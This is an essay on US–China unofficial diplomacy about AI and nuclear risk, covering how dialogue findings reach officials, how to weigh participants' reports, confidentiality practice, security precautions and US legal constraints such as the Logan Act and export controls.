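The claim rests on the accounts of Shanahan, an anonymous colleague and the Brookings team, who all took part in unofficial talks. They know what Chinese experts said, but they did not negotiate the statement. Sullivan, who did, has described more than a year of work between the governments. On the day of the agreement, he told reporters that it showed how the two countries could manage risk responsibly while they compete, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).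 Beran said of the military talks that the government tested an idea unofficially and then used the result, but no official seems to have publicly said the same of this statement.

Unofficial talks may well have shown American officials that the narrow principle was achievable, and accustomed some Chinese experts to it. Shanahan's "only" is too strong, given the official effort. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the declaration was not a formal agreement, so the unofficial talks would have had to prepare Beijing for only a modest step.

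Unofficial experts have continued to work on related dangers. NTI (2026) describes a second Chinese-American dialogue on nuclear "fail-safe" measures, which protect against accidental or unauthorised use. The conveners committed to a detailed workplan for 2025–2026 and planned a third meeting in Beijing for about October 2026. The Americans were also invited to a Track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha, where serving officials could hear their findings directly. Briefing the Americans before that forum and debriefing them afterwards would have given Washington a better record than it seems to have for the talks before 2024.

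### How unofficial ideas reach policy

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy call this movement of ideas "transfer". *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, uses the word for the spread of a dialogue's effects beyond its participants to other groups, practices or policies. The review distinguishes dialogues meant to produce proposals for official talks from those meant mainly to build relationships. The briefing cycle is designed for the first kind, although a relationship built at one meeting may be why an expert speaks frankly at the next.

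The most useful evidence on how transfer works comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, compiled a list of seventy-nine unofficial projects from 1992 to 2004, interviewed nineteen people who had run such projects, and held two workshops with others. They found that organisers tried to influence officials in five ways:

- sending recommendations or information to decision makers;
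- choosing participants with influence or expertise;
- involving foreigners who could apply pressure;
- giving the group a recognised role, such as advising on policy;
- lobbying.

Most organisers relied chiefly on choosing influential participants. They put a lot of work into the invitations, but many had only a vague idea of what the participants would do when they got home. Çuhadar and Dayton judged it most effective to contact the official negotiators and mediators directly, or to have members of the dialogue join the official talks, often as advisers. Before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, for example, an Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem passed its ideas to the American mediators, who tried some of them in the negotiations.

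Even direct contact works only if the official team is willing to listen. Çuhadar and Dayton take this condition from *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (Çuhadar 2009), which compared four dialogues on water and Jerusalem. A perfect briefing can still have no effect if the negotiator has already decided to ignore outsiders. The cycle begins with a question from an official because people are more likely to read an answer they asked for.

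Çuhadar and Dayton call the projects "silos", whose members knew only vaguely what similar groups were doing. The organisers rarely coordinated with one another, and some blamed competition for donors' money. An official who holds pre-briefs with several American groups can reduce the problem by telling one group that another has already asked the same question, if both groups agree.

This research has clear limits. Most of the projects dealt with two peoples in a violent conflict, and some brought together teachers or teenagers, whereas talks on AI between the United States and China involve technical experts from two powerful states, and many of the Chinese experts work for state institutions. Çuhadar and Dayton say organisers' beliefs about what makes transfer succeed remain untested, and Fisher and colleagues describe some of the evidence on the effects of dialogue as dubious. Comparison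 is also difficult because, as Peter Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, "Track Two" has no easy definition. *Incorporating Best Practices into Design and Facilitation of Track Two Initiatives*, a review of research on transfer, offers organisers a checklist and advises them to choose participants, agenda and goals with transfer in mind. The advice is sensible, but nobody has shown that following it changes what governments do.

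### When officials stop taking part

It has become harder to find officials who are willing to listen, as these dialogues require. Besides the complaints of less contact under Trump, participants told CSIS of a "diminished demand signal" for new ideas from both governments. This also creates a personal risk for Chinese experts, because an original suggestion may look like a departure from the party's line if no official has shown interest in new thinking. Some of these experts told CSIS that they were giving more of their time to dialogues with other countries.

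The National Committee's summaries of its economic dialogue are consistent with these complaints. After the New York session of July 2025, which covered AI in financial systems, the Chinese delegation briefed the committee's corporate members and visited think tanks. The summary lists no government department, in contrast to the five offices listed for April 2024. After the April 2026 session in China, the American team visited think tanks and the US embassy in Beijing, but the summary mentions no meeting with a Chinese ministry. Brief public summaries may omit meetings, so they can't prove that officials on either side stayed away.

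The Pentagon has written rules that make contact with outside groups harder. In July 2025 it began vetting every outside event its officials were invited to. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it would not lend its name to organisations and events that "run counter to the values of this administration". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the restrictions more formal in a memorandum of 15 September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the memorandum favours events with broad audiences and lets the department turn down hosts it considers unprofessional. It also allows officials to engage with institutions that disagree with the department.

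The services then wrote their own procedures. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025) requires written approval for anyone to speak at or attend an outside organisation's event in an official capacity. For a colonel or a civilian of similar grade, the first general or senior executive in the chain of command decides. The request must identify the host, any other known participants, and whether the meeting is off the record. It may also need a legal and ethics review.

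A closed dialogue fits these rules badly. The National Guard Bureau's *Request for Participation in External Engagement* (2025), a form for the same purpose, asks how an event will help the Guard to reach new audiences and deliver information widely. A private meeting of twenty people would do neither. The form also asks whether the event will expose personnel to a broad range of perspectives, and an applicant for a Track 1.5 dialogue with Chinese experts could make a strong case that it will.

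The rules restrict briefings less than attendance. The Marine Corps notice exempts events that the department itself hosts, so officials could invite the Singapore team to the Pentagon for its pre-brief and debrief instead of going to the think tank. They would still have to follow the memorandum's general principles. The notice also exempts meetings between armed forces. It covers active, reserve and civilian personnel but does not mention retired officers, who make up much of the American side in talks on military AI. An officer who attends a Track 1.5 meeting in a private capacity seems to fall outside the notice's wording, but a cautious one would ask a lawyer first or not attend at all.

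The approval system appears to have still been in force in late 2026. *Conference Attendee Guidance*, from the military officers' association MOAA, says that the Air Force and Navy departments have approved participation in its February 2027 conference, but that attendees still need individual approval. In November 2026 Hegseth signed a further memorandum on contacts with Canadian personnel. Slayton (2026) reports in *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops* that it limits attendance at conferences and think-tank events. If American officers need permission to attend a think-tank event with Canadians, few will volunteer for one with Chinese experts.

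Unofficial groups tend to look for a different audience when no officials are listening. Çuhadar and Dayton found that after Israeli–Palestinian negotiations collapsed, organisers relied less on contacts with decision makers and more on the media and public campaigns. A group on AI might likewise publish its proposals. Officials could read them, but the group would have to leave out the most useful remarks, such as the laboratory expert's comment at lunch.

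The convener in Singapore can still write the debrief note if nobody in Washington will meet the team. Participants will remember the exchange better that week than a year later, and the next official who works on incident alerts may want to read the note. A dated page that separates the expert's words from the team's opinion would still be usable, as long as that official can find it.

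## Weighing what participants report

An official who finds the Singapore note still has to decide how much to trust it. The note accurately records the laboratory expert's prediction that Beijing "would probably accept" notices about escaped AI agents, but the prediction itself may be wrong. Some of the best evidence on how to judge such remarks comes from unofficial nuclear talks that American and Chinese experts held from 2004 to 2019. Several participants later reviewed what they had heard, and some of it can now be checked against later events.

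### Who was speaking, and for whom

The official first needs to know what the speaker could have known. David Santoro helped organise the nuclear talks, and Robert Gromoll, a former State Department official, took part in them. In *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall that some Chinese participants said only that "research was being done" on a subject, while others described policy debates and decisions at the highest levels. A description of a high-level debate deserves more weight than a general remark about research if the speaker could plausibly have seen such a debate.

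Participants with the authority to speak don't always have the relevant knowledge. A State Department spokesperson said in 2024 that nuclear issues are "often highly compartmentalised" within Chinese government circles, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). A retired general may therefore be allowed to speak without knowing the answer, and an engineer who knows it may not be allowed to give it. The Singapore expert probably understood how agents escape, but was guessing about what China's leaders would approve.

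Even experts who agree with one another can be wrong about their own government. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, attended most of the nuclear meetings. In *Taking Stock* (2020), he writes that the Chinese experts seemed unanimous in advising the Communist Party to accept President Obama's invitation to official talks on nuclear stability, and that the party rejected their advice. An American who asked every Chinese delegate whether the talks were a good idea, and predicted the party's decision from their answers, would have been wrong.

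The official should also ask whether the speaker meant the remark to reach Washington. The setting is a poor guide, because people can plan what they say in a corridor. Santoro and Gromoll recall that Chinese participants in the nuclear talks often stopped Americans in hallways to warn them about Japan. Several people making the same point in similar words is a better sign of planning. At a meeting in Beijing in late 2019, Chinese academics made what Santoro and Gromoll call "concerted and coordinated" comments about American military activity near China. Open disagreement suggests less planning. In 2008, according to Roberts, Chinese experts argued in front of the Americans about whether China should keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A planned message may still be true, and it shows what Beijing wants Washington to believe.

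### Agreement that exists only in words

The Thailand group's early confusion over the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" was a practical problem, because its members were also working on a voluntary code of conduct for using such weapons, according to DefenseScoop.

Shanahan did not give the two definitions, but an invented pair shows the danger. Suppose the Chinese use the term only for weapons that nobody can recall after launch, while the Americans use it for any weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself. If both delegations say they would ban such weapons, the Americans may report an agreement that covers far more weapons than the Chinese had in mind. If the Chinese then deny that the term fits a certain drone, the Americans may report a dispute about the drone when the two sides disagree only about the term.

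The nuclear talks had both problems. Chinese experts disliked the word "deterrence" because to them it suggested blackmail, so an American who spoke of strengthening deterrence could alarm them without meaning to. The two sides could also seem to agree about "strategic stability" while meaning different things by it. Americans meant a situation in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to start an arms race. The Chinese meant the whole relationship between the two powers, including American acceptance of China's rise. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the two sides needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of such basic terms.

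Terms used in AI discussions can be ambiguous too. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that such words can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. The word *tongbao* in the Singapore note needs checking because the expert may have meant a telephone call within hours or a summary sent after an inquiry. Only the call would help the American official in charge of incident alerts.

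Debrief notes can also lose a speaker's tone. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official told the Thailand group that a "75% safety level" would be enough, and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The former US official who told DefenseScoop about the exchange thought it might have been a joke. A debrief note saying "China accepts a 25% risk of accidents" would be badly misleading. The participant should write down the speaker's words, the reaction in the room and whether anyone asked the speaker to explain.

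### What the reporter has at stake

Conveners need to show funders that their dialogues are useful, and participants who have given up weeks of their time may want to believe it was well spent. These motives can affect even honest reports. A convener may remember one encouraging lunch better than two days of complaints. In Kimmel's poll, people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful than former officials on nearly every topic, so an official might reasonably discount their optimism a little. Former officials also have a reason to be pessimistic, because a failed negotiation reflects less badly on them if nobody could have succeeded.

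The causes participants advocate also affect what they report. Someone who has spent years warning about loss of control is likely to notice Chinese remarks that support the warning. It helps to ask participants for the exact words they heard before asking for an interpretation, and to question two members of a team separately. It is also useful to ask what went badly and who disagreed.

### Three reports or one

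Suppose that before the Singapore meeting the official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would accept notices about escaped agents. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose also that a well-placed Chinese expert would say "probably yes" 60% of the time if Beijing would accept, and 20% of the time if it would not. The expert is then three times as likely to say "probably yes" if Beijing would accept than if it would not.

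The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Each "yes" multiplies the first number by three:

- After one report, the odds are 9 to 7. The chance is 9 ÷ 16, or about 56%.
- After a second, they are 27 to 7, or about 79%.
- After a third, they are 81 to 7, or about 92%.

The second and third multiplications are valid only if the three experts reached their views separately. Suppose the second had heard the laboratory expert give a talk, and the third had read that expert's memo. Both would have repeated the opinion whether or not Beijing would accept, so their reports add nothing, and the chance stays at 56%. An official might build a proposal around the idea if the chance were 92%, but a 56% chance only justifies asking a question about it.

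If the Americans asked five experts and left out two who said no, 92% is too high. On the same assumptions, an expert would say no 40% of the time if Beijing would accept and 80% of the time if it would not, so each "no" halves the odds that it would accept. Two of them lower the odds from 81:7 to 81:28, a probability of about 74%.

Reports in this field often share an origin. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied unofficial nuclear talks with China. Its study, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014), reports that Chinese participants said they held coordination sessions before meetings. If a delegation has agreed on an answer beforehand, hearing it from ten members is no more evidence than hearing it from one.

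The same people also appear at different meetings. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese major general, often attended the nuclear talks, as well as conferences in Omaha, Washington and Singapore. By 2020 Yao had retired and joined the academic committee of the Tsinghua centre that runs the AI dialogue with Brookings. Officials in Washington could hear one person's opinion through five routes and mistake it for a Chinese consensus.

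Two witnesses to the same conversation can corroborate only what was said. After a meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, Santoro told Reuters that Chinese delegates had said China was not seeking nuclear parity with the United States, and Lyle Morris, another American delegate, confirmed this. Their agreement makes it very likely that the Chinese delegates said it, but no likelier that it was true. The same goes for the two Americans who heard the remark at lunch in Singapore.

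### What fifteen rounds of nuclear talks taught

Wheeler examined what Americans could learn about China's nuclear weapons programme from unofficial talks, as part of an assessment of the programme that Congress had ordered. The study focused on two linked series funded by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a part of the Pentagon concerned with weapons of mass destruction. One met in Beijing from 2004, with a retired four-star officer leading the Americans. The other met in Hawaii, where the participants were less senior and seemed to talk more openly. By the time of the study there had been fifteen rounds. The organisers consulted the Pentagon and the State Department before each meeting and briefed several government staffs and two military commands afterwards, which is close to a full briefing cycle.

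The clearest discovery was why China worried about the SM-3, an American ship-based missile that shoots down other missiles. In a series of presentations, Chinese experts explained that advanced versions, on ships near the American mainland, might stop the Chinese missiles that had survived an American first strike. Most Americans had not understood this worry because the United States does not routinely expect to station ships there for this purpose. The participants also learned about internal debates in Beijing, which Chinese experts mentioned far more at the June 2011 meeting in Hawaii than at any earlier round. These debates covered subjects from the size of China's forces to the conditions for joining arms control.

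China's intentions remained "veiled", in Wheeler's word. The Americans could not tell how closely the disagreements they saw matched the real debate inside the government. Chinese participants avoided anything operational and would not say when China might join arms control negotiations.

Wheeler concluded that the talks were worth continuing but that their value came only with time. The Chinese side was skilled at avoiding questions and reluctant to send its best-connected strategists. Repetition, official complaints and language problems took up much of each meeting. Above all, the Americans needed several rounds to learn whether a new remark was a personal opinion or an early sign of a change in policy. Santoro and Gromoll, who attended many rounds, agree. They found that people took three to five years to speak frankly, and that meeting the same people twice a year made a change of mood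 easier to notice.

The institute had helped to organise the early Beijing rounds, so it was not a neutral judge, but the modesty of its verdict makes that verdict more believable.

By this standard, the seven-year-old Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has had time to become informative, while a remark at the first meeting of a new series deserves caution. But nuclear arsenals change over decades, whereas AI experts can't spend five years agreeing on what an "incident" is if their governments need a working alert channel next year. AI experts do have the advantage that laboratories publish some of their work, so an American specialist can check a technical claim against it.

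### What became of the talks, and of what China said

Wheeler expected the ninth Beijing round in the autumn of 2014. *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2015) reports that it took place in February 2015 with some eighty people. By 2019 the two series had met twenty-two times and cost the Pentagon agency about $5 million. The agency then withdrew its support and formally ended both series in March 2020.

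The two sides give different reasons for the end of the dialogue. The Americans complained that China had failed to host the 2018 and 2019 rounds in Beijing, was sending less senior people and still refused official talks. In an essay in the collection that Roberts edited, Yao blames the worsening relationship, including American sanctions on a Chinese military department, visa problems and the harassment of Chinese participants at American airports.

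Detailed nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai in 2024 on a smaller scale, with about half a dozen Americans. In January 2026, Santoro spoke at a Japanese research institute about the Pacific Forum's dialogue with China. JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026) notes that one American priority was whether China's stated policy was consistent with its new capabilities. According to NTI (2026), a former Chinese partner in the series co-hosted a separate unofficial dialogue on nuclear security in July 2026.

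The Americans had this concern because Chinese participants had said for years that fears of a "sprint to parity" were unfounded. Soon after the series ended, evidence surfaced of what Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, calls a "crash nuclear build-up". The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. In Shanghai, the Chinese delegates still said that nothing had changed.

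The assurance may have been literally true, since the United States had 1,770 warheads deployed. But Americans who took it to mean that China's arsenal would stay small were wrong. Chinese experts had also warned them repeatedly that China might need a larger force if American missile defences improved, and that it could afford one. In 2008 they reported that party leaders preferred better weapons to many more of them, which may have been accurate then but out of date ten years later. A debrief note therefore needs a date, and officials should distinguish a statement about present policy from a promise about the future.

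### Can Beijing use such talks to mislead?

Sceptics think unofficial talks let Beijing shape American opinion without limiting what it does itself. Chinese delegates can repeat a reassuring message to influential Americans, who take it home and vouch for it. The assurances about parity are the sceptics' best example. Sceptics also point to the purpose of some Chinese organisations. When the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association opened in 2001, a Chinese vice premier said it would promote "China's international image", according to Wheeler. Some American experts told Roberts that China had gained more from the nuclear talks, partly by learning to criticise American policy more effectively.

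Unofficial talks can also become an excuse to avoid official ones. Chinese participants eventually argued that official nuclear talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going well. Kimmel describes a similar suspicion that, in AI diplomacy, Beijing will give up very little and use long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes.

Santoro replies that the United States had already published much of what its experts explained, while China published so little that even a small disclosure was valuable. In DefenseScoop, Shanahan admits to being cynical at times but says he goes into every meeting with "eyes wide open". Both defenders take part in unofficial talks. The Pentagon agency paying for the talks came to doubt their value. According to Roberts, one reason was that each meeting seemed to produce fewer new insights.

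The sceptics are most convincing about assurances, because a delegate can easily say "we do not want parity" and nobody can check it for years. They are less convincing about technical worries and definitions. When an American expert briefed the nuclear group on a missile defence system in South Korea, the Chinese participants asked such specific questions that Santoro and Gromoll concluded the Chinese had already analysed the system in depth. Beijing could fake that kind of interest, but doing so would take much more work than giving a false assurance.

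Officials can protect themselves by asking for something they can check. In the Singapore case, the next team could ask whether Chinese laboratories already have to tell a regulator when an agent escapes. If such a rule exists, an American specialist may be able to find its text.

### A grading scale for debrief notes

The official can give each important claim one of four grades. A single note may contain claims with different grades.

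| Grade | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A | A speaker who would know, clear wording, and support from an independent source or a document | Can shape a proposal |
| B | A speaker who would know and clear wording, but no independent support | Can shape a question and a fallback position |
| C | An informed guess about somebody else's decision, or a second-hand account | Can suggest a question |
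| D | Speaker's position unknown, meaning unclear, or a standard official line | Keep on file; do not rely on it |

The official writes the date of the remark and the claim's earliest known source beside the grade. If three notes name the same source, they count as one. The official also marks any assurance about future conduct and rechecks it after a year or when events cast doubt on it.

The expert's prediction about Beijing gets a C. It was clear and came from someone who knows the technology, but it concerned a decision that other people would make. The statement that nobody would hand over technical logs might get a B if it referred to the expert's own laboratory. The prediction could rise to a B if an official from the Chinese agency that would approve the notices made the same prediction, and to an A if that agency's published rules were consistent with it.

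## Setting rules for confidentiality, security and law

The official needed to know what kind of work the laboratory expert did in order to grade the expert's prediction, but the same detail could help someone in Beijing work out who had been talking. More specific reports are more useful to officials, but people speak freely only if they trust that nobody will trace their words to them. Chinese participants probably run the greater risk, because Beijing widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data. An expert who gets into trouble over one lunch will stop taking part, and colleagues will learn the reason.

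### What the Chatham House Rule allows

Many unofficial meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that created it. The published wording lets participants use the information they receive but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant, with no exception for governments. For example, a participant may tell an American official that Beijing might accept notices about escaped AI agents, and the official may use that in a negotiating paper. But the participant may not reveal the name or employer of the expert who said so, even in a closed meeting at the State Department.

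Hinting at who spoke can also break the Chatham House Rule. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a page of guidance for participants in an industry conference, warns against identifying a speaker "either explicitly or implicitly" and against circulating the list of participants outside the meeting. A convener who has promised to follow the Rule therefore can't give participants' names for the government's inventory of dialogues without their permission, but can list the kinds of institution they come from instead.

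Some organisations use a stricter version. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule*, from an Estonian defence think tank, adds that participants may not divulge that they received the information at that meeting. "Off the record" is stricter still in Chatham House's usage, but people use the phrase in different ways. The convener can avoid arguments by reading out a plain statement at the start:

> American participants will describe this discussion to officials in Washington, and we assume Chinese participants will do the same in Beijing. Nobody will name a speaker or their employer without the speaker's permission.

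The Chatham House Rule is a promise among the people in the room and has no legal force. An official who later reads the debrief note has not made that promise, so the convener should write the conditions at the top of the note.

### Reporting a remark without exposing the speaker

The usual solution is to describe the speaker's role, but a description that seems vague on paper can identify one person. Suppose the Chinese team in Singapore had ten members: one from an AI laboratory, three university computer scientists, four foreign policy scholars and two retired officers. "A technical expert from a Chinese AI laboratory", the phrase in the original note, fits only one of them. "A Chinese technical expert" fits four. A reasonable minimum is three people who match the description. The convener can then tell the official separately what the speaker was in a position to know:

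> A Chinese technical expert said Beijing "would probably accept" notices sent when an AI agent reaches someone else's systems. The speaker understands how agents escape but has no authority to approve such arrangements. They agreed that we could report this to US officials without giving their name or employer.

This version is safer but slightly less useful, because the official can no longer tell whether the remark about withholding technical logs came from someone whose own laboratory keeps such logs. The claim's rating therefore drops from B to C.

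The participant can write the last sentence of the note only after asking the speaker's permission. They can do this privately after the conversation by asking three separate questions: may I pass this on, may I say what kind of work you do, and may I use your name? Some speakers will be pleased, because they want their views to reach Washington. The note should record their consent, since a speaker who wants a remark passed on may have prepared it. The question will alarm others, and the participant should then offer to leave the remark out.

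Public reports usually describe participants as a group rather than individually. A Tsinghua CISS report on a China–Europe dialogue describes what the experts agreed on and where Chinese and European priorities differed. NCAFP (2026), a report on US-China relations from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, has a footnote explaining that it reflects only the authors' notes and is not a consensus document, so no participant has to defend its wording. Kelly and colleagues named themselves but described the people they met in side meetings only as researchers, officials, industry representatives and others. These practices protect speakers well, but an official could not use the resulting reports to judge how reliable any individual claim is.

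Anonymity also makes it harder to notice when two conveners are quoting the same scholar. With the scholar's permission, the conveners can compare names and tell the official only whether the names match.

### The two IAPS papers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published two papers on these problems. The first, *International AI safety dialogues* (31 October 2023), is mainly for organisers of talks among technical experts. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend a Chatham House norm but are less sure about keeping attendance secret. Secrecy lowers the political risk of taking part, but it denies participants the credibility they might gain from being seen to work on safety. They suggest naming only those who would benefit and saying openly that others attended. They do not think organisers could or should hide participants' identities from governments.

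They also suggest that organisers consider a public readout. If American and Chinese experts publish a shared concern, each country has less reason to assume that the other will ignore safety.

The paper describes three ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might come home more excited about powerful AI than worried about it. They might lose influence because others see them as dealing with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. They might also spread technical insights that help others build more capable systems.

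The second paper, IAPS's brief *Topics for Track IIs* (2 May 2024), focuses on secrets and distinguishes two dangers. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced a country's or company's systems are.

Participants can reveal a capability without describing it. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, Chinese listeners may infer that the company's models are close to posing that danger. Repeating an official's question from the pre-brief could have the same effect.

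| Subject | Safer to discuss | Riskier to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits; published safety policies | How a company audits a particular model; a sudden increase in its precautions |
| National regulation | What each country has learned from its rules | Dangers seen in unreleased models; details of national AI strategy |
| International rules | Red lines; possible new institutions | Evidence from experiments on unreleased models |
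| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Norms for publishing research | How companies protect their model weights, the numbers that encode a model's abilities |
| Technical safety | Detecting abnormal behaviour; stopping systems from seeking power; safe interaction between systems | Methods that also make models more useful, such as better human feedback in training |
| Testing models | Auditors' access; tests of whether a model can evade human control | Tests for offensive capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons |

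The distinction in the last row exists because testers often prompt or retrain a model to bring out the ability they are looking for, so instructions for a good biological weapons test may partly be instructions for obtaining the capability. It is less obvious how a rival would use a model that escapes everyone's control, although IAPS warns that even tests for loss of control can help people build better agents.

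Neither paper treats secrecy as an absolute priority. Guest and colleagues think the extra risk of spreading insights is small, because researchers who want to share them can already publish. The 2024 brief leaves open how much safety benefit is worth giving up to protect information.

Both papers predate Mythos and the official talks of 2026, and later advice focuses more on what governments should discuss directly. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compared more than forty policy and company documents from the two countries and set aside subjects that seemed too sensitive. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander proposed limiting official talks to cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026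 IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing official channel to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards.

Weapons threats and biosecurity ranked near the top of Kimmel's poll in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, but they are also the topics whose technical details are most dangerous to share. Unofficial experts can usefully discuss when a company should test for these dangers and who should see the results. They should leave the contents of the tests to officials, who can decide what to release.

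### The Logan Act

Critics of private diplomacy cite the Logan Act of 1799 more often than any other law. It applies to American citizens who, without authority, communicate with a foreign government or its agents, intending to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years. The question of whether the Act applies could arise during the dialogue itself, especially if a participant suggests an idea to a serving Chinese official at a Track 1.5 meeting.

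A pre-brief should reduce this risk. The Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion written for the attorney general, concludes that permission must come from the executive branch but needs no particular form. In 1961 a department lawyer thought private negotiations with Cuba over prisoners might have been legally doubtful if President Kennedy had not indicated that he had no objection. Hemel and Posner's *The Logan Act and its Limits* (2017) likewise argues that silent acceptance is enough if the government knows the nature and purpose of the contact.

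Written permission protects the participant but weakens the government's deniability. A reasonable compromise is a dated note recording that officials knew who was meeting and what they would discuss, and raised no objection. If officials have asked a participant to float a specific idea, the participant is entitled to clearer permission.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The Justice Department believes that a single message can be enough if it is meant to open an exchange, and that even friendly negotiations can involve a "controversy". Incident alerts might qualify on that reading. Hemel and Posner would require two-way communication, a specific conflict or policy, and a foreign official or someone clearly acting for the government. Their version would probably not cover contact with a professor at a Chinese state university, but an official of the Communist Party's International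 Department would be a harder case. Participants who only ask questions are safer on either reading, because the Act requires an intent to influence a foreign government or defeat US measures.

Prosecution under the Logan Act is unlikely, and a public accusation is a more realistic danger for participants today. The government has obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. But the Justice Department still considers the Act enforceable, and officials have used it in other ways. In 1917 the State Department said it would not invoke the Act against people who discussed peace in the abstract at unofficial conferences, but it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a peace conference in Stockholm, where some delegates had semi-official status.

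### Four other legal questions

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 could apply to a pre-brief or debrief. If a department creates or effectively controls an outside group to obtain its collective advice, the Act generally requires a charter, balanced membership and open meetings. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court declined to apply the Act to every group that an agency consults, and federal regulations exclude meetings at which officials seek facts or individual opinions. An ordinary debrief should therefore fall outside the Act. This is less certain if officials choose the members, meet them every month and ask for joint recommendations. The Act is less likely to apply if the convener chooses the team and each participant speaks individually.

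Once an official receives a written debrief for government business, the Federal Records Act will usually require the department to keep it, and anyone may request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The department can withhold properly classified information and some personal details. It may also try to withhold the debrief as part of its internal deliberations, but in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) the Supreme Court refused that protection for documents from outsiders who were arguing for their own interests. A debrief from a convener seeking a grant or a change in policy could face the same objection.

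Officials should never promise a Chinese expert complete secrecy, because it is hard to predict whether a particular note will become public. Sending the note to an official's private phone doesn't rule out disclosure, since the law requires officials to copy such messages to a government account. The National Security Council is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but the Presidential Records Act requires it to preserve its records, and the public can request many of them some years after a president leaves office.

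Export controls apply to what participants say and show at the dialogue. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover some technical information as well as goods, and the State Department's arms regulations cover military technical data and assistance. Explaining controlled information to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in Washington. Published information is generally exempt, but presenting information in a closed room does not count as publishing it. Discussing a public policy paper therefore carries little risk, while giving unpublished advice on correcting a fault in a military targeting system could be illegal without a licence. A specialist would need to assess the Thailand group's work on testing military AI. An official's informal approval at the pre-brief may help under the Logan Act, but it cannot replace an export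 licence.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is most relevant after participants come home. It can require people to register if they try to influence American officials or the public at a foreign government's request. A participant who reports what a Chinese official said faces much less legal risk than one who agrees to lobby for it. The boundary is uncertain because "request" can be read broadly, and the exemption for academic work does not cover political activity. Participants who are asked to carry a message should disclose the request, report the message as information, and refuse payment for delivering it.

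Section 951 of the federal criminal code is a separate law on foreign agents. *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes how Eileen Wang pleaded guilty in May to acting as a Chinese agent without notifying the attorney general. Chinese officials had directed Wang to promote their interests, including through propaganda. An honest debrief is very different from what Wang did, but a participant who starts taking instructions from a Chinese contact would be moving towards similar conduct.

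### Security without silence

The former official in the Thailand group expected to be watched and did not mind. That attitude is sensible for anything the Americans want Beijing to know, but it does not protect their other knowledge or the data on their phones.

Recruitment can also begin with ordinary professional contact. According to the Justice Department, Pauken, an American who pleaded guilty in 2026, worked for years under the direction of people known to be working for China. A contact called "Cathy" assigned Pauken to meet potential intelligence sources, give them a laptop and phone to communicate with her, and pass on their reports. Pauken received at least $100,000. Offers to pay for reports, provide free travel or supply a separate device deserve attention, even when they come from a familiar colleague.

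Before a dialogue, half an hour with a security officer is probably enough to cover the following:

- Bring a phone and laptop with no sensitive files, and do not use them to open work accounts.
- Assume that others can hear conversations in hotels, cars and restaurants.
- Agree on the few subjects to avoid, including unreleased models' capabilities, details of their security and American fallback positions.
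- Decline money, devices and private research assignments, and report the offer.
- Do not write down Chinese speakers' names beside their remarks while travelling, or discuss those remarks with them later by text message.
- Know whom to call if an official questions or detains you. People with security clearances should also check their duties to report travel and foreign contacts.

Officials can help by keeping secrets out of the pre-brief.

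The rules may tighten. In August 2026, lawmakers from both parties asked the administration to bar Americans from supporting Chinese and Russian civilian intelligence and security agencies, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). Dialogues are not the obvious target, but if the government defines "support" broadly, a convener whose Chinese partner has ties to a security ministry will need legal advice before the next meeting.

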